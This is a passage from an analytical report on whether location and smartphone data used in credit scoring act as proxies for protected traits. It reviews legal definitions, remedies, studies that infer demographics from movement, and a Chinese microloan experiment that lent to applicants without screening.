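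Prince and Schwarcz drop the requirement of intent. They define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral practice that is useful at least partly because it falls harder on a protected group. Their example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for breast cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it reveals a family history of cancer, so the insurer is using a proxy for genetic information. Most of the people it overcharges are Black, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race. The corresponding test for X is whether it still predicts default once the model accounts for the protected group. It does in Case 2 but not in Case 1.

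Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a protected trait might predict an outcome. Some traits cause it, as a gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness. Others reflect something hard to measure. Sex, for example, predicts car accidents partly because it reflects how carefully people drive, which insurers have found hard to measure. The rest matter only because they stand in for something a firm could measure but has not. Race probably predicts default mostly for this last reason, by standing in for income, savings and existing debts, although family wealth is harder to observe. A lender that adds those facts may find that location loses its predictive power. Prince and Schwarcz warn that extra data can also make a proxy more accurate and that collecting it reduces people's privacy.

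Computer scientists have proposed definitions in terms of cause and effect. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that lies downstream of the protected attribute and that people have chosen to label a proxy. If race affects where people live, and home affects whether they visit X, then X qualifies. A score R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

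P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′,

where "do" means setting the variable by intervention instead of observing it. Here the test asks whether the score would change if someone made an applicant visit X or stay away. It would in both cases, so both count as proxy discrimination once X has the label. The definition leaves open who should apply the label and on what grounds.

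*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts and colleagues, 2023) explains that direct discrimination, the nearest EU equivalent of disparate treatment, does not require intent. A firm can usually defend indirect discrimination by showing good reasons for it, but direct discrimination has almost no such defence. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model discriminates directly if it contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected trait and that criterion significantly influences a worse result for someone. Pregnancy has such a link to sex. They also think a credit model that rewards marriage discriminates directly in a country that forbids same-sex marriage.

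European courts have not said exactly how tight the link between a criterion and a protected trait must be. British courts require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible about religious clothing, but it refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin, because courts cannot presume that a country has only one ethnic group. District X would fail both standards, since one visitor in five belongs to B. Weerts and colleagues suggest that places of worship might pass, but a lender could object that some visitors, such as an electrician servicing the building, do not share the religion.

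| Definition | Is using X proxy discrimination in Case 1? | In Case 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Only if the lender chose X to avoid A | Only if the lender chose X to avoid A |
| Predictive power owed to group membership | Yes | No |
| Causal effect of a labelled proxy | Yes, if X has the label | Yes, if X has the label |
| Inextricable link | No | No |

Tschantz breaks these definitions into elements. The most basic are capacity, or how well a variable can recreate the protected trait, and use, or whether the variable affects the decision. Others include whether the decisions end up unequal, whether the variable causes the inequality, and whether the model uses the variable because of its capacity. X has capacity and use in both cases and causes the same inequality, so the cases differ only in the last element.

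Tschantz finds none of the definitions clearly correct. A feature's capacity to stand in for race also depends on the population. It may be uninformative about race across a whole state but highly informative in one city, so a lender's location model could be a proxy in only some of its markets. Almost every variable is at least weakly correlated with race, and Tschantz concludes that a rule against all proxies would prohibit almost all classification.

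### Is an accurate proxy legitimate?

Lenders can argue that they care only about repayment, that location predicts it, and that ignoring location would make safer borrowers pay for riskier ones. US law gives this argument some support. Where disparate impact law applies, a firm can defend a practice as a business necessity. Tschantz notes that this defence has come to cover almost anything that furthers a firm's goals, so it will usually cover a model built to predict default. Tschantz also cites the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitate to condemn accurate discrimination that nobody has noticed, because it does not spread hostile attitudes as open discrimination does.

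In Case 1, this argument from accuracy gives the lender a stronger reason to refuse people because of their race than to refuse visitors to X. If the lender could see the groups, it could approve all of B and none of A, and its default rate would fall from 12% to 10%. The law forbids such open refusal even though it would be profitable. Prince and Schwarcz make the general point that bans on using predictive traits exist to prevent certain outcomes for a group, and a proxy produces the same outcomes. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it barred insurers from setting premiums by sex even though sex helps predict claims.

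The argument from accuracy is much stronger in Case 2, since refusing visitors there would be reasonable even if everyone belonged to one group. But the lender still approves A at a quarter of B's rate, and it might narrow that gap by measuring what makes visitors risky, such as irregular pay, instead of using X. Sloan and Warner (2019) raise a different concern in *The Proxy Problem*, that proxies let one part of a person's life affect another, seemingly unrelated part. Someone who visits X to see a sister might reasonably object to paying more for a loan, whatever the statistics show.

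Prince and Schwarcz suggest, as one possible reform, requiring firms to persuade regulators that each variable has a potential causal connection to the outcome. They think a life insurer could make that case for baggy eyes, which suggest lack of sleep, but not for hairstyle.

Kesari and Verstraete give reasons to doubt that such explanations prove much. A lender could say that district X is full of payday lenders and betting shops and that people who go there are short of money. This explanation is equally plausible in both cases, but in Case 1 it is not the reason X predicts default. They also show that regulators use explanations to judge fairness as well as accuracy. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule excluding medical debt from credit scoring, which a court later struck down. Whether medical debt predicts default was disputed, but on their reading the CFPB's main concern was that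 people should not lose credit because they fell ill.

Testing whether a variable predicts the outcome, as they recommend, does not solve this problem, because the result for X is the same in both cases. The test would have to measure accuracy within groups.

Two other legal scholars, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, would deal with the uncertainty through the burden of proof. Their mock court opinion, set in the world of the film *Zootopia*, concerns a police force whose hiring software uses factors that correlate with both job performance and species. Nobody can tell whether the factors predict performance themselves or only by standing in for species. Grimmelmann and Westreich think the employer should lose unless it can show that its factors explain performance and do not merely correlate with it. The same rule in lending would make a location score hard to defend for any lender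 that has no group data.

### What the remedies do in each case

The simplest remedy is to drop the variable. Without X, every applicant in the example has an estimated risk of 15%, which is the cut-off, so the lender must accept all 1,000 or none. This discards real information about individuals in Case 2, but in Case 1 it loses nothing that distinguished members of the same group. With a full location trace, dropping X may have little effect in either case, because neighbouring districts, commuting distance and the time someone gets home all carry some of the same information. Kilbertus and colleagues show that removing a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any remaining feature, but a trip to X also affects when someone gets home.

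A subtler method keeps X but removes the part of its effect that comes from the group. Prince and Schwarcz take it from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The lender first trains the model with the group included, so that X gets credit only for what it adds within groups. It then scores every applicant as if they had the population's average group membership. In Case 1 the trained model is

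risk = 10% + 10 points if in A + 0 points if visiting X.

Half the applicants belong to A, so everyone gets 10% plus 5 points, or 15%. In Case 2, the model gives 12% plus 6 points for visiting X, and group membership adds nothing, so the scores stay at 18% for visitors and 12% for non-visitors. The lender still approves 20% of A and 80% of B. If visitors are instead safer than non-visitors within each group, the method gives visitors 13.5% and non-visitors 16.5%, and the lender approves the visitors it used to refuse.

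Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, proposes a variation for lending. The model is again trained with race as an input, but it then scores everyone as White. Lam reasons that a feature such as a zip code is linked to creditworthiness by two paths. One is a direct effect, for example through the local economy, which Lam considers legitimate. The other runs through race, which affects both where people live and their creditworthiness, and Lam considers this path illegal. Including race in training separates the two paths. A feature with only the second path, as in Case 1, should not be in the model.

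| Treatment of X | Estimated risk, Case 1 | Estimated risk, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it as it is | Visitors 18%, others 12% | Visitors 18%, others 12% |
| Drop it | 15% for everyone | 15% for everyone |
| Train with group, score at the average | 15% for everyone | Visitors 18%, others 12% |
| Train with group, score everyone as B | 10% for everyone | Visitors 18%, others 12% |

If the lender in Case 1 scored everyone as B, it would expect 100 defaults among the 1,000 applicants and get 150. Lam's method therefore treats the two groups equally but underestimates risk in one of them, and the lender would have to cover the losses from the 50 extra defaults.

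Lam tested the idea on a US government survey of mortgage borrowers. One model used race and all 1,012 features. Another left out race and the 89 features with a correlation above 0.05, in either direction, with being Black, as a cautious lender might, and its AUC was significantly lower. Scoring everyone as White recovered most of the loss. The test shows that deleting variables can make predictions less accurate, but not how approval rates would change. The data covered people who already had mortgages and contained no location traces.

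The method would also have trouble with location data, because the model can separate the effect of a place from the effect of race only if people of different races go there. Lam gives the example of historically Black colleges, which very few White students attend, and advises removing such values from the data. In the worked example, 100 members of B visit X, which is barely enough. A Black church or a mosque might have almost no visitors from outside the group, so the method cannot correct for the places that reveal most about a person. Someone would have to find and delete these places one at a time among thousands of grid squares or points of interest, and would need to know the visitors' race or religion to do so.

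Training a model with data on race may itself be unlawful. Lam acknowledges that Regulation B, which implements the main US credit discrimination law, forbids lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, with exceptions such as monitoring and self-testing. Prince and Schwarcz add that a lender that measures how strongly race predicts default might be tempted to use that information.

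Other proposals avoid this by regulating the inputs. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, named after the 2023 Supreme Court decision against race-conscious university admissions, suggests that lawmakers could cap how much proxy power a variable may have. Such a cap would treat X the same way in both cases, since X identifies a person's group 80% of the time in each. Prince and Schwarcz also consider allowing only factors that the law has approved in advance. US health insurance works this way, with four approved factors that include age and smoking. Such a list would exclude all location data, even data that measured individual risk, but they doubt that people see access to loans as a social good important enough to justify such a sweeping change.

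## Inference studies: what movement reveals about a person

The example of groups A and B assumed that one district drew 80% of one group and 20% of the other. To find out how much real movement differs between groups, researchers test whether software can infer traits from the travel of people whose traits they already know. The software predicts age and whether there are children in the household fairly well, income less well, and sex little better than guessing. Race, religion and health matter more to the argument about lending, but there is much less evidence on how accurately movement reveals them.

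### Travel diaries from the Seattle area

*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used household surveys that the Seattle area's regional planning agency ran in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Each covered between 5,100 and 6,000 people, who listed their trips with the purpose, means of transport and any companions, and reported their age, gender, income and household.

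The researchers turned each person's trips into a graph, with a node for each kind of destination, such as home, gym or school, and an arrow for each trip. One feature they computed from it measures how often destinations link up in loops:

clustering = 3 × triangles / connected triplets.

Someone who goes from home to the gym, then to a shop, then home scores 1, because the trips form one triangle and three connected triplets. Returning home between the gym and the shop gives a score of 0, because the trips no longer form a triangle. Other features describe daily patterns, such as chains of errands, or measure the share of trips a person takes alone, with family or with others. Uğurel and colleagues added these to ordinary measures such as trip purposes, departure times and distances.

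The study ran two tests with four types of model. The first tested the models on a random fifth of the people from all three surveys, who were held back from training. The second trained the models on the 2017 and 2019 surveys and tested them on the 2023 survey. The table gives the best result from any model, next to the score for always guessing the most common class. For outcomes with several classes, the AUC is the average across classes.

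| Trait | Commonest class | Accuracy | AUC | Commonest class, 2023 | Accuracy, 2023 | AUC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (six bands) | 31% | 53% | 0.85 | 30% | 49% | 0.83 |
| Number of children (four classes) | 69% | 81% | 0.86 | 67% | 76% | 0.83 |
| Household income (five bands) | 54% | 56% | 0.69 | 59% | 59% | 0.62 |
| Gender | 49% | 55% | 0.63 | 48% | 52% | 0.57 |

The income row shows why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Accuracy rose in 2023 only because more households earned over $100,000, and a model that put everyone in that band would have been equally accurate. The AUC also fell.

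The age result is less impressive for lending than it looks. About 14% of the participants were under 18, and the share of trips to school was the feature most strongly related to age. Loan applicants are adults, so a lender would not have these easy cases.

Some of the drop in 2023 may be because the random test was too easy. The surveys covered whole households, and a random split of individuals can put a wife in the training data and her husband in the test data. They share an income and children, and often a car, so a model could score well by recognising the household.

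Uğurel and colleagues call the links between travel and personal traits "weak, noisy, and highly context dependent". No feature had a correlation with gender above 0.08. Higher earners in Seattle used public transport more, which the researchers attributed to office workers commuting downtown. A model trained there would wrongly associate bus use with higher income in a city where poorer people take the bus.

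Travel diaries also record details that raw GPS data doesn't. Software can estimate the purpose of a trip and the means of transport from a GPS trace, and Uğurel and colleagues cite F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of up to 0.76 for purpose and 0.92 for transport. But it can't detect companions unless the same company also tracks their phones, and companions were among the most informative features. The diary test may still understate what a lender could learn, because its features record that someone went shopping but not which shop or neighbourhood they went to.

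### Passive phone traces

In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used the kind of data a lender might buy: the locations of 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China, collected by smartphone apps over one week in March 2024. From 18 features, such as spatial range, regularity and variety of places, a model separated people with above-median incomes from the rest with an AUC of 0.708. The AUCs were much lower for sex (0.559), being 40 or older (0.555) and white-collar work (0.545). Age was far harder to detect than in Seattle, which fits the suspicion that schoolchildren made age easy to detect there.

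The same supplier provided both the movement traces and the personal traits. If it had estimated incomes partly from where people live and travel, the income result would be partly circular. The 18 features were summaries of the traces, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model using the full sequence of places might infer more about people's traits.

A firm may not need training data from people whose traits are known. In *HiCoTraj*, Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) rewrote location traces as diaries with venue names and asked two small language models to list the facts, describe the lifestyle and then guess the trait. For income, the prompt asked the model to judge, among other things, whether the shops were premium or discount and the neighbourhoods affluent or working-class. The better model was right 44% of the time for age (four classes, 25% by random guessing), 29% for income (six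 classes, 17%) and 25% for education (five classes, 20%). Always naming the most common class would do better than random guessing. The 6,000 people were simulated, so the results depend on how the simulation's designers tied traits to travel.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision*, used census figures instead. If region g has a share p(d | g) of each group d, and members of group d average μ(d) visits to some kind of place, then the region's average is

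ν(g) = Σ p(d | g) μ(d).

Suppose one region is 80% group A and 20% group B, another is the reverse, and residents average 3.4 visits a month to a certain type of place in the first region and 1.6 in the second. If each group behaves the same way wherever it lives, members of A must average 4 visits and members of B must average 1. A firm can therefore learn that these visits suggest membership of A without anyone stating their group. The method works better when regions are more segregated and fails if they all have the same mix.

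Li and colleagues developed a method for generating realistic artificial movement traces. On a panel with known age and gender, its traces were 12% to 69% closer to each group's real movement, depending on the statistic, than those from a model that ignored the groups. They did not test race, though the method would suit it well because neighbourhoods are segregated.

### Ethnicity, religion and health

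Riederer, Zimmeck and colleagues (2015), in *I Don’t Have a Photograph, but You Can Have my Footprints*, collected the locations of public Instagram photos. Paid annotators judged the ethnicity of 1,015 users in New York and Los Angeles from their pictures. White users tended to range farther in a day than Black and Hispanic users. Eight of the 18 comparisons between white users and a minority group were statistically significant. Between minority groups, one of 18 was significant, about as many as chance would produce. At night all groups had similar ranges.

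These are differences between group averages. Riederer and colleagues did not report how often a model could correctly predict an individual's ethnicity. The ethnicity labels were also uncertain, since the annotators agreed only fairly well and apparently marked some white Hispanic users as non-Hispanic.

Riederer later helped build a tool that guesses a person's age, ethnicity, income and whether they have children from their social media trail. Columbia University's *Columbia and Google Researchers Identify New Privacy Concerns for Mobility Metadata* calls the guesses relatively accurate but gives no figures. The review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes a study of 159,530 social media users that inferred gender, age, education and marital status, but not ethnicity, from check-ins (posts announcing that the user is at a named place).

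The argument that movement data can reveal a person's religion or health rests mostly on the kinds of places they visit. *Inference attacks on geolocated data*, in ERCIM News, lists places of worship, party headquarters and specialist clinics among the stops that can reveal highly personal information, but does not measure how often they do.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 10,000 people are Muslim. On most Fridays, 80 of the 200 go to a mosque, and so do 10 of the other 9,800, who may work there or next door. A lender that labelled all 90 as Muslim would be right about 89% of them but would miss 120 of the 200 Muslims. The AUC of this feature is 0.70, about the same as for income in Shenzhen. But the income model gives weak evidence about nearly everyone, while mosque visits are close to conclusive for a few people and reveal little about the rest.

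Software also has to match the phone to the right building. Wang and colleagues assigned each stop to the nearest mapped place within 50 metres. In a dense street, that radius could include a mosque, a pharmacy and several flats, so a real feature would probably be noisier than the invented one.

### Daily movement compared with the home address

A full location trace should reveal roughly what a postcode reveals, although software does not always find the right home. De Sojo and colleagues tested their home-detection algorithm on 500 people tracked in 2020, during the pandemic. The homes it identified were correct 72% of the time on a lenient setting and 88% on a strict one, but the strict setting identified no home for many more people.

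Research on segregation gives some idea of what movement away from home adds to a home address. *The Effect of Limited Mobility on the Experienced Segregation of Foreign-born Minorities* (2024) compared the people who live around someone in Sweden with the people that person encounters while out. It used an index on which values near zero indicate a mixed environment. For native-born Swedes, the average was 0.385 based on where they lived and −0.053 based on daily encounters. Some segregation remained, with daily encounters scoring above 0.2 or below −0.2 in 73% of areas in Malmö and 28% in Stockholm.

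The review *Socio-spatial segregation and human mobility* (2024) cites several studies in which people experienced less segregation during the day than where they lived. The difference was smaller on the outskirts of Swedish cities, where people travel less. In a Beijing study of segregation by education, residential and daytime segregation had a correlation of 0.646, so segregation at home accounted for about 42% of the variation in daytime segregation.

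Neighbourhood also affects how far and how regularly people move. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the demographics and buildings of US neighbourhoods and asked them to rate each one low, middle or high on several measures of its residents' movement. The best models were right 58% of the time.

Daytime stops alone might give a lender a weaker proxy for ethnicity than the postcode does, because a city-centre shop that everyone uses reveals little about any one customer. But adding daytime stops to the home address can separate neighbours whom a postcode treats alike. For example, two people in the same mixed postcode may attend a Black church and a Polish one, a difference that appears only in their location data.

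### Who is missing from the data

Commercial location panels are large but incomplete. Abrar and colleagues used a panel from the data company Cuebiq that covers nearly 70 million devices, about 20% of the US population, but had to drop neighbourhoods with too few users. In Shenzhen, Wang and colleagues began with 4.18 million devices, of which only 2.31 million had enough data on at least six days of the week. They then excluded couriers and taxi drivers because dispatching software influences their routes. That exclusion makes sense in a study of travel, but a lender would receive applications from these workers too.

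People whom location data covers poorly differ from those it covers well. *Geography of Emotion* (2015) compared census tracts in Los Angeles by whether social media users had checked in there. Tracts had 2,009 Hispanic residents on average, but those with more than three check-ins had 1,113. The share of residents with a bachelor's degree was 19% across all tracts and 30% in the tracts with more than three check-ins. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) compared how much data each user in a US smartphone panel produced with poverty, age, sex, education and ethnicity in the user's home tract. It concludes that data bias occurs everywhere but takes different forms in different places, so a lender could not fix it with one national correction.

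Gaps in location data can change a score even when the person's behaviour is the same. The invented borrower with stops at home, work, a supermarket and a clinic had an entropy of 0.875, an average distance of 5 km and a 10% predicted chance of default. If the phone had missed the supermarket and the clinic, work would be the only stop left besides home. The entropy would be 0.918, the average distance 9 km and the same model's predicted chance of default 13%. Cheap phones with poor batteries seem likely to miss more stops, and if they do, poorer applicants would get worse or at least less reliable scores.

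A lender might refuse people with no location trace, which would make a phone with good coverage a condition of credit. It might instead score them without location data, which is fairer but gives up the promised benefit for the people who lack ordinary records. Thin coverage also makes the training data worse, because a region's score based on three visitors is mostly chance.

### How strong a signal has to be

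Privacy studies often test whether someone can learn a particular person's trait or identify the person behind an anonymous trace. A much weaker signal can matter in lending, because a lender applies the same score to thousands of people.

Suppose that two groups of equal size apply, and the lender's score follows a bell curve of the same width in each, with the averages d standard deviations apart. The chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other is then

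AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone guessing a person's group from the score would be right with probability Φ(d/2). The table assumes that the lender approves the top fifth of all applicants.

| AUC between the groups | Correct guesses about one person | Approved, favoured group | Approved, other group | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 54% | 23% | 17% | 0.74 |
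| 0.63 | 59% | 26% | 14% | 0.51 |
| 0.71 | 65% | 30% | 10% | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues predicted sex from movement data with an AUC of 0.56, which is barely better than chance. But if a lender used such a score to choose among 50,000 applicants of each sex, it would approve about 3,000 fewer of one sex than of the other.

These gaps are larger than most real lenders would produce from movement data alone, because the table assumes that the score captures the whole signal about group membership. That could happen where the groups repay at different rates and the lender has little other information, as is often the case for applicants with thin credit files.

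Passive traces revealed income better than any other trait, and income may account for much of the accuracy in the modelling studies. But bank records would give a lender a far more precise figure than a prediction from movement data with an AUC of 0.71. Any further information in the movement data could reflect sex, ethnicity or illness as easily as reliability.

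## A field experiment that lent without screening

A lender can get repayment data on the people it normally refuses only by lending to some of them. A Chinese microloan company did this in December 2017. Lu, Zhang and Li used the results in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction* (2019) to compare phone and movement data with the information lenders usually request. They published a later analysis, *Profit vs. Equality?*, in 2023.

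### What past approvals hide

The company normally approved 40% to 45% of applicants. Its staff decided by hand, using facts such as age, education, income and home city. From 2 to 22 December, the company instead approved a random 40% of applicants, making one loan to each of 5,214 people. The researchers followed repayment for 13 months and counted a loan as a default if the borrower had not paid it off three months after the due date. They compared these loans with 5,450 that the staff had approved in September.

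| | Staff-approved loans, September | Loans without screening, December |
|---|---|---|
| Every instalment on time | 31% | 15% |
| Late at least once, but repaid in full | 33% | 25% |
| Default | 36% | 59% |
| Average profit per loan | 75 RMB (about $11) | −729 RMB (about −$109) |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the default rate among the people the staff would have refused. If the September loans were typical and the staff would have approved 40% to 45% of the December applicants, then 75% to 79% of the rest defaulted. On that estimate, more than a fifth of these people did not default, so the staff would have been wrong to refuse them.

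Ordinary loan records omit these people, and the borrowers they do include are not representative of applicants. Staff who approve someone on a low income have often seen something else that reassures them, so the low-income borrowers in the records are not typical of low-income applicants. A model trained on the records may then give income the wrong weight.

Lu and colleagues trained models on the September loans and tested them on the December borrowers. With conventional data, the F1 score was 0.17, compared with 0.40 for a model trained on December loans. With phone and movement data, it was 0.55, compared with 0.68. Testing the September models on other September loans, as most studies do, gave results similar to those for the full December sample, so that test would have missed the drop in performance. Some of the drop may be due to the three months between the samples, since Björkegren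 and Grissen's models also did worse on later customers.

The same thing happened in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender that approved 1,967 microloans at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the normal way. Estimates of a model's AUC based only on accepted borrowers were typically off by 0.12, which is more than CreditPrint's gain over simpler features. Adding refused applicants to the test, with estimated outcomes, cut the error to 0.01. Adding them to the training data, also with estimated outcomes, improved the models only modestly, so random approvals remain the better evidence.

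Such experiments are also expensive. The Chinese one lost the company an average of 729 RMB a loan, or about 3.8 million RMB ($570,000) in total.

### The 117 features

The researchers turned each application into 117 features in four families.

- **Conventional data** covered age, sex, education, marital status, children, job, income, home ownership and the average disposable income in the applicant's home city. It also included the loan terms, the stated purpose of the loan and the applicant's history with microlenders.
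- **Online shopping** came from Taobao and JD.com, two large Chinese shopping sites. The features counted purchases of durable goods, game products, and a group that included medicines and tobacco, along with money moving through the payment service Alipay.
- **Phone use and mobility** combined calls and texts, time spent in different kinds of apps, and GPS data. From the GPS data the researchers took the number of cities a person had visited and how often each week the person was in official, commercial, recreational and public-service places.
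- **Social media** covered followers, likes and the emotional tone of posts on the microblog Weibo. Only 31% of the borrowers had an account.

The behavioural data came from the six months before the application, so a lender could have used it to decide whether to lend, unlike much of the GPS data in Tan and colleagues' study. The company collected it with applicants' authorisation, and Lu and colleagues describe no way to apply without authorising this. The results would therefore exclude anyone unwilling to share six months of movements and messages to get a small loan.

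### How much the phone data improved prediction

The researchers trained several kinds of model on two-thirds of the December loans and tested them on the remaining 1,738. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, did best. One version sorted borrowers into the three repayment classes. Others predicted the share of instalments a borrower would pay and the profit on the loan. For these the table gives R², the share of the variation that the model explains.

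| Data | F1, three classes | R², share of instalments paid | R², loan profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Phone use and mobility | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Conventional, shopping and phone combined | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Phone use and mobility data did far better than conventional data, and adding the other two families of data barely helped. Lu and colleagues conclude that a lender may need only one source of alternative data.

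An R² of 0.79 is remarkably high. It implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the predicted and actual share of instalments paid, among borrowers whose data were not used to train the model. In Björkegren and Grissen's study, the best single phone feature had a correlation of 0.16 with repayment. Six months of detailed app and GPS data should outperform call records, but the 2019 paper doesn't explain so large a difference, and data from another lender would be the best check. The test borrowers also applied in the same three weeks as the training borrowers, which makes prediction easier than it would be for later applicants.

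Lu and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for mobility, but they ranked individual features by shuffling each one among the borrowers and measuring how much worse the model became. Average income in the home city ranked first, followed by playing games on the phone, buying game cards, and visits to official, commercial and recreational places. Visits therefore contributed something, but the ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by deleting the GPS data, because app use or spending might make up for it. Home-city income is also a kind of location data, supplied by the applicant's address, so even the conventional benchmark scored people partly by where they lived.

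### Profit

The lender in this experiment made loans without using a model to choose borrowers. The researchers later ranked the test borrowers by predicted risk, assumed that the lender had approved only the safest 5%, 10% and so on, and added up the profits those loans had actually made.

With conventional data, profit peaked at 98,200 RMB, at a 50% approval rate. With phone-use and mobility data, it peaked at 113,100 RMB, 15% more, at a 45% approval rate. The researchers estimated that using all four families of data together raised profit by 22%. Phone data helped most when the lender approved few applicants. When only the top 5% were approved, profit was 50% higher with phone data than with conventional data, but at a 65% approval rate there was no gain.

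These totals cover only the roughly 540 microblog users in the test sample. Many bad loans lost between 2,000 and 4,000 RMB, while a good one earned less than 1,000. Replacing a loan that loses 3,000 RMB with one that earns 500 raises profit by 3,500, so the 14,900 RMB difference between the two models equals about four such replacements. Lu and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

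The conventional model, used as the benchmark, also did surprisingly well. At a 45% approval rate, it earned about 380 RMB a loan, five times what the staff's September approvals earned, although its data explained only 5% of the variation in profit. Microblog users may have been better customers than the rest, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

*Profit vs. Equality?* reports that smartphone data raises profitability by 42% and social media data by 33%. The sample again had just over 5,200 borrowers, so the increase from 15% must come mostly from the analysis, which simulated a much larger set of lending policies. Phone data gives the larger gain in both versions, but the size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers calculate it.

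### Who gained access

The strongest evidence that alternative data can widen access comes from comparing the people each model would approve. Lu and colleagues used each of four models to select the best 45% (243 people) of the test borrowers who used the microblog. They then described the people selected by only one model.

| | Past approvals, conventional data | All applicants, conventional data | Past approvals, all data | All applicants, all data |
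|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices shared with the last model | 142 | 170 | 212 | 243 |
| Average disposable income in home city (RMB) | 54,016 | 52,040 | 46,779 | 42,541 |
| Income level (coded scale) | 5.54 | 5.28 | 4.57 | 4.35 |
| Education level (coded scale) | 4.26 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 3.73 |
| Home owners | 57% | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| Loan relative to income | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

Each column heading gives the loans and data used to train the model. Better training data and more kinds of data both moved approvals toward people with lower incomes, less education and homes in poorer cities. These people also repaid well enough to raise the lender's profit. A plausible reason is that a lender with only conventional data judges applicants from poor cities largely by their city, whereas data on individual behaviour lets it identify the reliable ones.

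The comparison exaggerates the shift, however. Any two models agreed on many of their choices, and all four agreed on 126. The third and fourth models shared 212 of their 243 choices, so the last column describes at most 31 people. Every model approved the same share of applicants, so access moved from richer applicants to poorer ones without growing overall. The poorer ones were also borrowing more relative to their incomes.

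In *Profit vs. Equality?*, smartphone data improved the measure of financial inclusion by 23% and social media data by 18%. Online shopping data could reduce inclusion, perhaps because spending tends to follow income. The claim that "alternative data" helps poorer applicants is therefore too broad, even at this one lender.

### Sex, ethnicity and other protected traits

Lu and colleagues examined income, education and region, which are not the traits that discrimination law mainly protects. Their models used sex, age and marital status as inputs, but none of these appears in the comparison of approved borrowers, which lists only features with significantly different averages. The comparison included so few people that it could have missed a sizeable gap. The data did not include ethnicity, religion or disability, so the experiment cannot show whether visits to particular places acted as proxies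 for them.

*Profit vs. Equality?* suggests that smartphone activity helped because it was "more orthogonal" (less closely related) to sensitive demographic attributes than conventional data. Conventional data includes income and education themselves, so this is an easy standard to meet. Wang and colleagues' results from Shenzhen showed that movement is also related to income.

Lu and Li also co-wrote *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a study of sex bias in lending at what appears to be the same company. It used a month in which the lender approved everyone to find out which applicants would have repaid. Among the applicants who would have, the staff's approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. A model trained on the staff's approvals had a gap of 7.5 points, and removing the staff's estimated biases from the training data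 reduced it only to 5.6. The model's inputs included no movement data, so the study doesn't show whether GPS would widen or narrow the gap. Its results also seem at odds with the 2019 paper, in which men made up a larger share of approved borrowers than of all applicants.

The missing test matters because supporters of alternative data often expect such data to help women. IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, makes that case for women who run small businesses in *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026). Lu now works on models that infer protected traits from permitted data. His research overview, *To Benefit both Profitability and Inclusiveness*, describes such inference as a growing concern with detailed behavioural data, although he proposes using it to make lending fairer.

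### Late fees and the borrowers who defaulted

The company charged a fine for each late instalment, and Lu and colleagues counted the fines as profit. They also tested ranking applicants by how likely they were to pay late but in full. At a 20% approval rate using phone data, this earned 74,000 RMB, compared with 69,600 RMB for choosing the people least likely to default. Lu and colleagues recommend the approach to lenders with limited funds. A more accurate model used this way would approve more people who struggle to pay on time, and the loans might not benefit them.

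The company made a profit on 2,375 loans, but borrowers repaid only 2,113 in full, so at least 262 loans were profitable even though the borrower defaulted. According to Hu and colleagues, the lender reports defaults to the government's credit record system and to a blacklist that microlenders share, and it sends reminders to the borrower's contacts even before the borrower defaults. If the company did the same in the experiment, lending without screening left about 3,100 people with a damaged credit record.

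Lu and colleagues measured the lender's profits and the mix of borrowers, but not whether borrowers were better off. Researchers in Nigeria did measure this, in a trial where a lender approved half of the participants whatever their credit score, with first loans of up to about $36, according to J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria*. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, found that automatic approval made people feel better off after about three months and had no large effect, good or bad, on income or spending. This is reassuring about very small loans, but the Chinese loans were several times larger, and the researchers in Nigeria stopped measuring before long-term damage from a default could appear.

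### Lenders in regulated markets

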